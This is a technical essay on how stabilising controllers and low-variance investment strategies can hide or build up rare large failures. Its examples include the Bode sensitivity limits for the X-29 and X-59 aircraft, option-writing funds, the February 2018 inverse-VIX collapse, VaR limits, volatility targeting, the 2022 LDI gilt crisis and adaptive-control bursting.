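An unstable pole p is the rate at which a deviation grows without control, as e^(pt). The law for a stable plant and controller follows from treating ln S as a function of a complex variable s. S has no poles or zeros in the right half of the complex plane, so ln S has no singularities there, and by Cauchy's theorem its integral around the boundary of that half-plane is zero. The boundary consists of the imaginary axis and a very large semicircle. The semicircle contributes nothing because ln S ≈ −L shrinks faster than the arc grows. The integral along the imaginary axis must therefore be zero, and its real part is twice the integral above.

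An unstable pole p makes S zero at s = p. Dividing S by (s − p)/(s + p) removes this zero without changing |S| on the imaginary axis, where the factor has magnitude 1. But the logarithm now behaves like 2p/s on the semicircle, so the semicircle's contribution no longer vanishes, and including it makes the integral πp.

For a stable plant, the areas above and below |S| = 1 on a logarithmic scale are thus equal. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it elsewhere. Stein (2003), in the printed version of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, explains that in practice the amplification has to fit below some *available bandwidth*, though in principle it could spread thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. Real hardware follows its model only up to that bandwidth, because structures flex, actuators lag and computers sample at finite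 rates.

Suppose the available bandwidth is 40 rad/s and a controller reduces all disturbances below 10 rad/s to a tenth. The logarithmic reduction has an area of 10 × ln 10 = 23, which must be balanced by an equal area of amplification over the remaining 30 rad/s, so the average amplification there is e^(23/30), or about 2.2. A minimum-variance controller suppresses frequencies where the nominal model has strong disturbances and amplifies those where it has weak ones. If a disturbance moves from 5 to 20 rad/s, perhaps because a machine nearby changes speed, its contribution to the variance rises from 1/100 of its uncontrolled value to nearly five times its uncontrolled value. A record of calm operation would not reveal this because it does not contain the new disturbance.

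### The X-29 and the X-59

An unstable plant reduces the model error a controller can tolerate, even before any performance is required. Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings and an unstable pole of about 6 rad/s in some flight conditions. Flying it by hand would be like balancing a stick 30 cm long. Stein estimated its available bandwidth at 40 rad/s and wanted good control up to 3 rad/s.

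The estimate needs only a simple shape for |S|. Let it rise in proportion to frequency up to the performance bandwidth Ω₁, stay at its peak M up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and equal 1 beyond that. Bode's integral becomes

Ω₁(ln M − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M = πp,

which gives M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]. For the X-29, M = exp[(π·6 + 3)/40] ≈ 1.73. A peak of M guarantees a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)), which is 34° here, while the usual military requirement is 45°. Raising the performance bandwidth from 3 to 10 rad/s increases M to about 2.06 and lowers the guaranteed phase margin to 28°.

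Stein concluded that no controller could do better under these constraints, and that the design teams could have known this before they began. They had used automated methods that hid the limit. The X-29 flew only after its developers obtained relief from the specification, and it then completed 374 flights without incident. Stein's rule of thumb is to have an available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole.

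In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025), Grauer of NASA re-examined the estimate with detailed models of the aircraft. The integral was accurate to every digit shown. The estimate's weak point was the available bandwidth, which Stein put at 40 rad/s and attributed to structural vibration and the computer's sampling rate. But the first structural modes were near 70 rad/s, and the sampling was fast enough. Grauer traced the figure to the actuators, which begin to lag at about 20 rad/s, and to compensation in the control law that extended the usable range. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, so an engineer can't determine it from the hardware alone. Using 20 rad/s in the formula would give a peak of 3.0 instead of 1.73.

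The real loops were also less robust than the formula suggests. In the two most unstable models, with poles of 5.1 and 5.2 rad/s, the peaks were 2.7 and 2.0, whereas Stein's values predict about 1.6. Both models had phase margins of about 35°, close to what he had calculated.

Grauer then applied the analysis to the X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed for a quieter sonic boom. Its worst unstable pole is only 3.1 rad/s, but its structural vibrations start at 33 rad/s, which leaves less bandwidth for control. Across 203 flight conditions, the formula underestimated the peak when it used bandwidths guessed from the hardware. The gain and phase margins computed directly from the models were still acceptable for the mission, although the project had set lower requirements than the usual military ones. Grauer found the estimate instructive but "too imprecise" for design, and prefers margins from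 detailed models together with Monte Carlo simulation (many runs with randomly varied conditions). At the start of a project, the estimate can still show that a specification is likely to be out of reach.

### When actuators reach their limits

All these calculations assume that the actuator can deliver whatever the controller commands. If the actuator has limits, an unstable plant can reach states from which no controller can bring it back. For example, if ẋ = x + u and u is limited to between −1 and 1, full control at x = 0.99 gives ẋ = −0.01, and the state slowly returns. At x = 1.01 it gives ẋ = +0.01, so the state keeps moving away whatever the controller does.

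LQG theory assumes no such limit, so it computes a finite variance for this plant at any noise level. With Gaussian disturbances, the real state will eventually cross the limit, however small that variance is. Lower variance delays the crossing, often enormously, but does not change what happens afterwards.

Limits on an actuator's speed have a similar effect. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller, small commands produced an ordinary response with a large overshoot. Larger commands drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and a slight increase beyond that made the aircraft diverge. The Swedish Gripen fighter, also unstable, crashed on landing in 1989 after oscillations in which its actuators saturated. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded.

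Stein's most serious case is the Chernobyl reactor, though he warns that his account is simplified. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced still more steam. On the night of the accident, the control system held power steady at 200 megawatts, but doing so used up most of the means of controlling it. Almost all the control rods had been withdrawn, leaving six to eight in the core when the rules required at least 30. When steam began to build up, the controller inserted its three available banks of rods at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. Operators had also switched off automatic shutdown circuits that could have stopped the reactor in time.

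### What a reviewer should ask for

Before anyone designs a controller for an unstable plant, it helps to ask for the ratio of available bandwidth to the fastest unstable pole, and for the evidence behind the bandwidth figure. If the ratio is below about ten, the project probably needs faster actuators, a less unstable plant or a lower specification. Repeating the estimate with half the claimed bandwidth shows how much the conclusion depends on that figure.

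A design should come with stability margins for the complete loop, including its filter, delays and sampling, at every operating point. Many stability proofs for model predictive control assume that all states are measured, so they do not cover a controller that estimates them. Flight control commonly requires margins of a factor of 2 in gain, up or down, and 45° in phase. Grauer notes that these margins are useful because they correspond to physical modelling errors, such as a wrong mass or inertia or a missing delay.

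A small simultaneous change in gain and phase can destabilise a loop even when both margins are large, so the reviewer also needs the peak of |S|. A peak below 2 guarantees a phase margin of about 29°, and a peak below 1.3 guarantees 45°. In a system with several loops, testing one loop at a time can miss a dangerous combination of errors, so the analysis has to vary the errors in all the loops together.

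Designers should also express phase margins as a delay in seconds, so that they can compare them with the longest delay the network, sensor or computer could add. In Doyle's plant with both states measured, raising q from 1 to 1,000 improves the phase margin from 62° to 87°, but the delay that the loop tolerates falls from 0.27 to 0.045 seconds because the controller reacts faster.

The designer should then vary physical quantities such as mass, friction and sensor calibration in both directions, and report where stability ends. Alongside the nominal variance, the designer should report the variance and margins of at least one detuned alternative. If a few per cent more variance would double the tolerated error, the designer should explain why the tighter controller is worth having. A plot of |S| shows which disturbances the controller amplifies, and somebody who knows the site should say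 whether any of them could occur.

Linear analysis leaves out the actuators' limits on range and speed, so engineers should also run simulations that include them. These should start from the largest credible disturbance, increase it until control fails, and give the distance to failure in physical units. In operation, engineers should log how much actuator range remains as well as how steady the output is, and make the shutdown system hard to disable. Where it is safe, they should also measure stability margins on the running plant, as engineers did in flight on the X-29, and repeat the measurement after any change to the plant or the controller.

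## Checking an investment strategy for rare large losses

Engineers can find a controller's weaknesses by simulating changes to the system it controls, but an investor often sees only a fund's past returns. Those returns may have low variance only because the event that would ruin the strategy did not occur in that period. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the fund holds and how its rules change those holdings when prices move.

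### Does the steadiness come from selling insurance?

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. The investor who writes (sells) the put collects a premium and owes the shortfall if the asset ends below the strike. With strike K and final price S, the writer's result is

premium − max(K − S, 0).

Suppose an index stands at 100 and a fund writes a one-month put with a strike of 90 for 0.30. In most months the fund keeps the 0.30. If the index drops to 70, the fund loses 19.70, which is more than five years of premiums.

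Buyers usually pay more for such insurance than it pays out on average, because they need the money most in a crash. Suppose a crash has a 1% chance each month and a claim that pays 100 in a crash costs 3. Ignoring interest, the seller gains 3 with probability 0.99 and loses 97 with probability 0.01. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 9.95, so the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.20. If months are independent, the annual ratio is about 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the S&P 500 from 1926 to 2000. The loss may also be missing from the data, as with policy B earlier, because a five-year record of this strategy has a 55% chance of containing no crash.

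Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, derived the highest Sharpe ratio that a manager without any forecasting skill can reach by trading options. Let pᵢ be the true probability of state i, and p̂ᵢ the probability implied by market prices, which is the cost of a claim paying 1 in that state, adjusted for interest. The square of the highest ratio is

Σ p̂ᵢ²/pᵢ − 1.

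In the crash example, 0.97²/0.99 + 0.03²/0.01 − 1 = 0.04, and the square root of this is the 0.20 above. The best portfolio loses most in the states where p̂ᵢ/pᵢ is highest, which for a stock index are usually crashes.

In one example, an index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631 over a year. For each unit of the index, the manager sells 2.58 puts with a strike of 88% of today's price and 0.77 calls with a strike of 112%. A call is the right to buy, so selling calls gives up most of the gain above the strike. This raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748. With the same inputs, the standard deviation of the return falls from about 17.5% to 12%. But if the index loses 30%, this portfolio loses about 75%. It loses everything if the index falls by 37%, which is roughly what the S&P 500 lost in 2008.

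A very high Sharpe ratio is itself a reason for suspicion. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always knew which half of the companies in their industry would do better over the coming year. From 1981 to 1999, a fund that bought the better half and bet against the other half would have made money every year, yet its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26 because the size of the gains varied.

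According to press reports, the hedge fund Integral Investment Management boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. It cited profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. Its strategy appears to have included writing puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

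Selling insurance against crashes is a legitimate business, and part of the premium is fair pay for bearing the risk. Problems arise when investors mistake the premium for skill or when the seller lacks the money to pay a claim. A reviewer can estimate what the current holdings would be worth if the market fell by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and option prices rose as they would in a panic. The reviewer should also check whether the fund borrows more after losses, because Goetzmann and colleagues show that doing so can also raise the Sharpe ratio after a bad start.

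*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll and Welch, 2007) describes a measure that managers cannot game with such trades. It resembles the average of a power utility function over the return history, so it penalises a large loss heavily. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz) pairs it with a "doubt ratio" intended to flag manipulated records. Both use past returns, so neither can penalise a crash that has not happened yet.

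### The inverse-volatility funds of February 2018

The VIX index measures the volatility that option traders expect in the S&P 500 over the next month. Two exchange-traded products, with the tickers XIV and SVXY, let investors bet against the VIX by holding short positions in VIX futures, which gain when the futures fall. Both products gained more than 181% in 2017, when volatility reached a record low.

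On Monday 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by 4.1% and the VIX rose by 115.6%, far above its previous one-day record of 64.2%. *Historic Vol Spike Rattles 2 Inverse VIX ETPs* (Roy, 2018) reports that the futures XIV and SVXY had bet against rose by a weighted average of 96.1%. The net asset value of an XIV note dropped from $115.55 to $4.22, and that of an SVXY share from $103.73 to $3.96. After a fall of that size, an investment that had just grown from 100 to 281 would be worth about 10. Bloomberg's *The Day The Vix Doubled* (2019) puts XIV's total assets at $1.9 billion before the session and $63 million after it.

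The products' own trading made the rise worse. Suppose an inverse product has assets A and a short position of the same size. If futures rise by a fraction r, its assets shrink to A(1 − r) while the position it owes grows to A(1 + r). To make the two equal again by the end of the day, it has to buy back futures worth

A(1 + r) − A(1 − r) = 2Ar.

Inverse products with assets of $1.9 billion have to buy $380 million of futures after a 10% price rise, which pushes the price up and makes further purchases necessary. A product that promises twice the daily gain of the futures also has to buy 2Ar, where A is its assets and r is the fractional price rise, so it does not offset the demand from the inverse products.

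Other traders knew this. BIS's *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) reports signs that they began bidding up futures at around 15:30, ahead of the purchases due before 16:15. At 16:08, 115,862 contracts changed hands in one minute, about a quarter of the market. The CFA Institute, summarising a 2021 article by Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen, attributes the collapse to this rebalancing combined with the products' large share of the futures market.

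Investors also had trouble seeing the loss as it happened. The index provider, S&P Dow Jones Indices, had an undisclosed quality control called Auto Hold. When a new index value moved too far, Auto Hold treated the change as a data error and kept publishing the previous value. The SEC (2021) found that XIV's published value therefore stayed fixed, well above what the notes were worth, during parts of the hour after 16:00. The provider paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

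XIV was never steady from day to day. *Complex short Vix products draw fire as vol plumbs lows*, an article published before the collapse, mentions a 17% loss in XIV after one sharp market move and warns that a jump in volatility could force the products to buy, setting off a feedback loop. This weakness came from XIV's daily rebalancing rule and its size, so a reviewer could have found it without data from a comparable day.

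### Does the minimum-variance portfolio have worse extremes?

Minimising variance can concentrate a fund's tail risk even if the fund trades no options. For example, a fund might hold two independent assets with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The minimum-variance weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so the fund puts 80% in the less volatile asset and 20% in the other, for a portfolio variance of 0.80. If the less volatile asset then falls by ten of its standard deviations, the portfolio loses 8. Weights inversely proportional to the standard deviations, 67% and 33%, raise the variance to 0.89 but reduce that loss to 6.7. A ten-standard-deviation fall in the other asset would then cause the same loss.

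Sornette, Andersen and Simonetti generalised this in *Minimizing volatility increases large risks* (1998). They assumed that large returns follow a stretched exponential, whose density falls off roughly as exp(−|r/r₀|^c). The exponent c is 2 for a Gaussian, and a smaller c means a heavier tail. They also assumed that transforming each asset's returns separately makes them jointly Gaussian. For uncorrelated assets with symmetric tails of the same shape, they proved that the minimum-variance weights give a higher kurtosis than the weights based on standard deviations, unless all the variances are equal, in which case the kurtosis is the same.

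They then tested the idea on daily data for the S&P 500 and the Swiss franc from 1971 to 1998. The kurtosis figures below use the scale on which a Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

| Share in the S&P 500 | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.42 | 22.9 |
| 37.5% (minimum variance) | 2.28 | 12.5 |
| 12.5% | 2.85 | 7.2 |

Moving from the minimum-variance portfolio to the third one raises the variance by 25% and lowers the kurtosis by about 40%. Most of that drop comes from dividing by the square of a larger variance, because the average fourth power of the deviations falls by only about 10%. The first row also shows that reducing variance can improve the tail, since an investor who moves from 50% to 37.5% does better on both measures.

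Much of the difference may come from 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. If the franc had not moved that day, the minimum-variance portfolio would have fallen by about 13 times its standard deviation, which would account for about a third of its kurtosis.

The ranking by value-at-risk (VaR) depends on how rare a loss the investor considers. The minimum-variance portfolio has the lower VaR at the 95% level. Sornette and colleagues calculate that the ranking reverses only at about the 99.93% level, which corresponds to a loss seen roughly once in five years. Their sample contains about five days that extreme, so the reversal relies on the fitted curve. This is compatible with Rigamonti's result that minimum-variance portfolios did well on the worst week in twenty.

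Andersen and Sornette (1999), in *Have your cake and eat it too*, give a more extreme example using Chevron shares and the Malaysian ringgit. The minimum-variance portfolio held 90.5% in the ringgit, which was stable for most of the period but fell sharply in the Asian crisis of 1997–98. A portfolio with 62% in the ringgit fluctuated more on most days, but had smaller extreme moves and a higher return. The comparison uses hindsight, because both sets of weights come from the same period used to judge the portfolios. It still shows that an optimiser can put most of the money into an asset whose usual stability depends on a policy that may fail.

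Errors in the estimated covariances are a separate problem. *Large deviations and portfolio optimization* notes that variances and covariances are quite unstable in practice because volatility comes in bursts. Even if they were constant, an optimiser would favour combinations whose variance the sample happens to understate. For N assets and T independent Gaussian observations, with N and T both large and q = N/T, the optimised portfolio's variance is about (1 − q) times the true minimum in the sample and about 1/(1 − q) times the true minimum on new data. With 100 shares and 250 days, q is 0.4, so the variance on new data is about 2.8 times the variance in the sample.

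A reviewer should ask for the variance on data that the optimiser did not use, and for the portfolio weights computed from different periods. If the weights change a lot, the optimiser is probably fitting noise. It also helps to calculate the loss from a ten-standard-deviation fall in each holding separately, and to limit any holding whose loss would be much larger than the others.

### Does a risk limit move losses beyond the limit?

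Many firms use a VaR limit to control large losses, but the limit does not restrict the size of a loss beyond the threshold. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out how a manager with a fixed budget maximises expected utility under such a limit, which requires final wealth to stay above a floor with probability at least 1 − α.

The solution has three regions. In good states, the manager acts much like an investor without a limit. In middling states, the manager buys just enough protection to finish at the floor. The manager leaves the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, uninsured because protection costs the most per unit of probability there. Paying for protection in the middling states leaves the manager with less wealth in the worst states than they would have had without the limit.

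In a small example, an investor with 100 and logarithmic utility faces a good state with probability 60%, a middling one with 39% and a bad one with 1%. Interest is zero, and claims on the three states cost 0.8125, 1.25 and 2.5 times their expected payouts. The table shows the size of the effect by comparing the investor's best final wealth under three rules.

| Rule | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
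| No limit | 123.1 | 80 | 40 |
| At least 95 with 99% probability | 108.3 | 95 | 35.2 |
| At least 95 always | 105.3 | 95 | 95 |

The VaR limit reduces the 99% VaR from 20 to 5 and the standard deviation from 22 to 9.4, but it increases the worst loss from 60 to 64.8. Protecting against the bad state as well would cost the investor about 3 in the good state. Whether that is worth paying depends on the consequences of a loss of 65, which an investor who looked only at the VaR and the standard deviation would have no reason to consider.

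Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead. In their model, a manager under that limit loses less in the worst states than a manager with no limit.

The result is a theorem about an idealised market in which the manager can trade continuously and insure any state separately. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, find that the problem is milder when prices can jump, because the manager then moves closer to full insurance. In models of the wider market, Basak and Shapiro find that managers with VaR limits increase volatility when prices are falling, whereas Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that they tend to reduce volatility, though in some cases they make extreme losses more likely.

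The basic incentive doesn't depend on these details. If a trader's only position is a written option with a 0.9% chance of having to pay out, it adds nothing to a 99% VaR, however large the payout would be. A reviewer can look for such positions by asking for the mean loss beyond the limit, and by comparing the worst scenarios with those of the portfolio the manager would hold without a limit. Bank regulators have since moved away from VaR for market risk, partly for this reason.

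### Does the rule force selling in a shock?

Basak and Shapiro's manager meets the limit once, at the end of the period. A fund that recalculates its risk every day may have to sell while prices are falling. Volatility targeting makes this explicit. The fund sets

exposure = target volatility / estimated volatility,

where volatility is the annual standard deviation of returns. With a 10% target, a fund holds 88% of its money in shares when estimated volatility is 11.4%, and 40% when it is 25%. A rise from the first figure to the second makes it sell more than half its shares. The same increase in volatility forces larger sales after a calm period, when exposure is high. Going from 10% to 11% cuts exposure by 9 percentage points, while going from 25% to 26% cuts it by 1.5.

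How quickly the fund sells depends on how it estimates volatility. Suppose it averages squared daily returns with weights that halve every 20 days, and the market falls by 4% in a day after a period of 11.4% volatility. The estimate rises to about 16% and exposure drops from 88% to 62%. If the weights halve every 90 days, exposure drops only to 79%, so the fund sells less at first but loses more if the fall continues. With either weighting, a one-day fall like that of October 1987 would cost the fund about 18% before it could react, despite its 10% volatility target.

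These funds were unusually exposed in autumn 2026. *Volatility-Control Funds Neared Record Equity Exposure, Raising Selloff Risk* (2026), HedgeCo.Net's summary of a Reuters report of 1 October, gives estimates from several banks:

- Deutsche Bank put the funds' equity allocations at the 98th percentile of their range since 2010.
- Barclays estimated that a typical fund with a 10% target held about 88% in equities. A mildly bearish scenario could take that below 40% and lead to more than $100 billion of selling, whereas further calm might bring only about $25 billion of buying.
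- UBS estimated in late August that a two-standard-deviation move could trigger five times as much selling on the way down as buying on the way up.
- JPMorgan also expected a volatility spike to cause sharper selling than further calm would cause buying.

Banks estimate the funds' total assets at $300 billion to $500 billion. If every fund followed the simple formula, cutting exposure from 88% to 40% would mean selling $144 billion to $240 billion of shares, so the Barclays figure is plausible. That figure describes a scenario, though, and actual sales depend on how quickly each fund reacts.

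Selling can also be costly if prices recover soon afterwards. Global equities fell steeply on Friday 20 November 2026. The following Monday, *Equities set to jump as buyers step in after Friday's deep sell-off* (Sebastian, 2026) forecast a strong opening in the United States. A fund that had cut its exposure in between would gain less from such a rebound. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that sharp swings have triggered further selling by systematic strategies.

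Historical evidence nevertheless favours volatility targeting in shares. In *The Impact of Volatility Targeting*, Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues (2018) compared American shares with and without it from 1927 to 2017, scaling both to the same overall volatility of 10%. Targeting raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.40 to between 0.48 and 0.51. It reduced the mean loss in the worst months and the largest fall from a peak, but it also reduced the gains in the best months. The method works because high volatility tends to persist, while average returns after volatile months are no higher than after calm ones.

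Across more than 60 assets, volatility targeting consistently made extreme returns less likely, but it improved the Sharpe ratio only for equities and corporate credit, with a negligible effect for bonds, currencies and commodities. Five of the study's six authors worked for the investment firm Man Group and the sixth advised it, so independent tests matter. *Tail Risk Targeting* (Rickenberg, 2019) found that targeting VaR or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) gave a higher Sharpe ratio and better protection against drawdowns than targeting volatility. In that study, an investor who especially dislikes losses would not pay anything to switch from a fixed portfolio to a volatility-managed one.

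These tests use historical prices, so they show what one investor would have gained by selling into those markets, but not how far prices would have moved if funds worth hundreds of billions had sold at the same time. Volatility targeting is therefore a reasonable choice for a small fund in liquid shares, but riskier when many others use the same rule. A fund can reduce forced selling by setting a floor on its volatility estimate. With a floor of 15%, exposure cannot exceed 67%, so a rise in volatility to 25% requires the fund to cut exposure by 27 percentage points instead of 48. The floor also lowers returns in long calm periods.

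### A hedge that needed cash

In September 2022, a shock to British government bonds (gilts) forced pension funds to sell even though their hedges were working as intended. A pension scheme owes payments decades ahead, and the present value of those payments rises when interest rates fall. Many schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI), holding gilts, often with borrowed money, so that their assets and liabilities would move together and the gap between them would vary much less.

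Suppose a scheme owes pensions worth £300 million. Its LDI fund puts in £100 million and borrows £200 million to buy £300 million of gilts. If yields rise by one percentage point and both gilts and liabilities lose about 20% of their value, each falls by £60 million, so the scheme is no worse off. But the lower liabilities produce no cash, and the fund now has only £40 million of its own money supporting £240 million of gilts. To return to the original ratio, it needs another £40 million or must sell £120 million of gilts. A total rise of 1.7 points would wipe out the fund's original £100 million.

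After the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September, 30-year gilt yields rose by more than a percentage point within days. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter of 5 October that the four-day rise was more than twice the largest since 2000. He wrote that LDI funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. Those sales would have pushed yields up further and caused more calls for cash. The Bank began buying gilts on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion by 14 October.

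In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, and hold further resources for other risks and day-to-day movements. The Pensions Regulator put this into its guidance the following month. In the example above, a rise of 2.5 points costs about £150 million, so the scheme would have to commit £150 million instead of £100 million to hedge the same liabilities. That leaves £50 million less for investments with higher expected returns.

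For any hedge that uses borrowing or derivatives, a reviewer should ask how much cash the hedge would require after a market move larger than any on record, how many days the fund would have to raise that cash, and which assets the fund could still sell if other funds were selling them too.

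## Checking whether calm operation is building up risk

A fund that targets a fixed volatility holds the most shares at the end of a long calm period, so a sudden fall would cost it most then. Other stabilised systems can become more vulnerable the longer they run smoothly. An adaptive controller may run short of informative data, firms may borrow more, designers may use up spare capacity, and managers may prevent the small failures that used to limit the large ones. Variance can stay low throughout, so a reviewer has to measure whatever is changing, such as the precision of the controller's estimates, the firms' debt or the remaining spare capacity.

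### When good control produces bad estimates

An adaptive controller re-estimates its model while it runs. Take a process whose deviation y from the target grows by an unknown factor a at each step, and which also receives a random shock e. The controller subtracts the growth it predicts from its estimate â, which leaves

y(t+1) = (a − â(t))·y(t) + e(t).

Suppose the controller uses only the latest step and picks the value of a that would explain it without any shock. Its new estimate is â(t) = â(t−1) + y(t)/y(t−1). Substituting the process equation for y(t) gives

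â(t) = a + e(t−1)/y(t−1).

The error is therefore the last shock divided by the deviation just before it. With a shock of 0.1, the error is 0.1 if that deviation was 1, but 10 if control was excellent and the deviation was only 0.01. In the second case, the current deviation is about 0.1, mostly from the shock, and the controller turns it into about −1 at the next step.

Patzelt, Riegel and colleagues (2007), in *Self-organized critical noise amplification in human closed loop control*, proved that this rule produces a power-law tail. The probability of a deviation larger than Y falls only as 1/Y, because a large deviation requires an earlier one very close to zero, and the chance of a deviation falling within a given distance of zero is proportional to that distance. The variance is therefore infinite, even though the rule minimises the expected squared error given the last two observations.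 The controller acts too strongly because it treats a poor estimate as exact. Åström's turn-off effect is the opposite problem, in which a controller acts too weakly because it allows for uncertainty.

In the same study, seven people used a computer mouse to try to keep a cursor on a moving target. The target moved away from the cursor, and it moved faster as the gap grew, much like a stick balanced on a fingertip. Each person's average power-law exponent ξ was between 2.5 and 3.4, compared with 1 for the basic model. The paper's exponents are one higher because they describe the probability density. Adding a fading memory and a delay to the model brought it closer to the human data, but Patzelt and colleagues had difficulty matching every feature with one set of parameters. An earlier explanation is that the tails come from random variation in how strongly people correct, close to the limit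 of stability. Patzelt later found that balancing behaviour changed qualitatively with training, depending on how the subjects were rewarded, so the fluctuations aren't just a fixed property of nerves and muscles.

Control engineers had met a related problem, *bursting*, which Brian Anderson analysed in 1985. An adaptive loop runs quietly for a long time, oscillates violently, and then settles again. For example, suppose y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t), where a and b are both 1, and the controller applies u = −k·y with k = â/b̂, the ratio of its estimates of a and b. As long as k stays at 1, the data determine only a − b·k. Estimates of 1 and 1 fit as well as estimates of 0.1 and 0.1, and noise can move the controller from the first pair to the second with no visible effect. With the first pair, an error of 0.15 in â raises k to 1.15, which is harmless. With the second, the same error raises k to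 2.5, and each deviation is then 1.5 times as large as the last, with the opposite sign. The burst provides the data needed to tell a from b, so the estimates recover.

A longer memory makes such errors rarer. In simulations without delay, Patzelt and colleagues found that using m additional observations raised ξ to m + 1, because the estimate is then very wrong only if all the recent deviations were small. Two additional observations are enough to make the variance finite. But old data mislead a controller when the process changes. In simulations with a delay, and with the value of a changing every 30 steps, lengthening the memory made large deviations rarer at first and then more common.

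Engineers can also add a *probing signal*, a small deliberate variation in the control action. If the estimate is roughly right, its standard error after N steps is about

1/√(N(1 + d²/σ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks and d is that of the probe. The probe also multiplies the variance of the output by 1 + d²/σ². Halving the error therefore takes either four times the memory or four times the variance. Memory is cheaper if the process is constant. Probing is worth its cost if the process changes too quickly for a long memory, or if feedback ties two parameters together, as in the bursting example. The controller can reduce the cost by probing only when the standard error passes a limit, and by leaving its estimates unchanged when the data are too quiet to improve them. The log should record that standard error alongside the output. If large deviations tend to follow unusually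 quiet stretches, the estimator is a likely cause.

Suppressing fluctuations has this effect only in some adaptive systems. In *Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets*, Patzelt and Pawelzik (2012) simulated a market where traders with successful strategies gained money and therefore more influence over prices, which removed predictable price changes. When the traders responded to recent price movements, the settings that reduced the average price change most also produced the heaviest tails. When they responded to random signals from outside the market, with all signals equally likely, price changes became small and followed a Gaussian distribution. The instability therefore depended on traders responding to price movements that their own trades had caused. The largest moves tended to follow patterns that had not occurred for a long time, so it's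 worth recording how long it has been since an automated system last received similar inputs.

### How calm increases exposure

People also take more risk when conditions are calm. Suppose a bank borrows until a three-standard-deviation fall in its assets would use up its capital. It can hold assets worth 3.3 times its capital if the standard deviation is 10%, and 16.7 times if it drops to 2%. A one-standard-deviation move in asset prices changes its capital by 33% in both cases. But an unexpected 10% fall in asset prices would cost the bank a third of its capital in the first case and 167% in the second.

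Brunnermeier and Sannikov's *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* examines this for a whole economy. Productive "experts" borrow from less productive households to buy capital goods. After small losses, the experts pay themselves less and keep the goods. Larger losses force them to sell to the households, who pay less, and the lower prices cause further losses. When outside shocks become smaller, the experts pay out more of their profits and keep a thinner cushion against losses, a result the paper calls the *volatility paradox*.

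The table shows some of their results. Outside risk is the size of the shocks to capital, and self-generated risk is the extra price volatility from forced sales. Crisis means that households hold some of the capital. Times are in the model's own units.

| Outside risk | Highest self-generated risk | Expected time until a crisis | Share of time in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.64% | 24.2 | 14.2% |
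| 5% | 6.69% | 31.8 | 6.8% |
| 1% | 6.51% | 26.4 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 6.33% | 3.1 | 3.1% |

The paradox is milder than its name suggests. Halving outside risk from 10% to 5% delays crises and cuts the share of time spent in crisis by more than half. Below 1%, further reductions make crises arrive sooner but barely change the share of time in crisis, so the crises must be shorter. The worst self-generated risk barely changes with outside risk and depends much more on how far prices fall when the experts have to sell. The model fits the quiet years before the 2008 financial crisis, but one episode is weak evidence for the mechanism.

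Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics calls risk *endogenous* when it arises from how market participants interact. A pandemic is exogenous, because nothing traders do causes it. In *The paradox of perfect supervision*, he argues that rules designed to make each bank prudent can create endogenous risk, because banks with similar models have to sell the same assets at the same time, as British pension funds had to sell gilts in September 2022.

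Brunnermeier and Sannikov favour rules that make financial firms retain earnings in good times and that are relaxed in downturns. They warn that a badly designed capital requirement can bind in a downturn while having little effect on borrowing beforehand. Danielsson instead prefers variety among institutions to larger buffers. His article is an argument without data, but unlike a buffer, variety can provide a buyer whose rules don't require selling. Regulators could reasonably want both, because buffers make forced sales rarer and variety makes them less damaging.

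The floor on estimated volatility suggested earlier for volatility-targeting funds would also give the bank described above a buffer. In calm periods, a floor of 6% limits the bank's assets to 5.6 times its capital instead of 16.7, and a 10% fall in their value then costs 56% of the capital. The bank gives up two-thirds of its calm-period profit if profit is proportional to assets, but its capital becomes steadier, with the standard deviation dropping from 33% to 11%. A supervisor who allows variety among firms, however, has to accept that their results will differ more from one another in ordinary years.

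To detect growing exposure, a reviewer can calculate the loss from a shock of fixed size, such as a 10% fall, at regular intervals over several years. A shock scaled to recent volatility would not reveal the change in this example, because a fall of three standard deviations would always cost the bank exactly its capital.

### Spare capacity and the shocks nobody planned for

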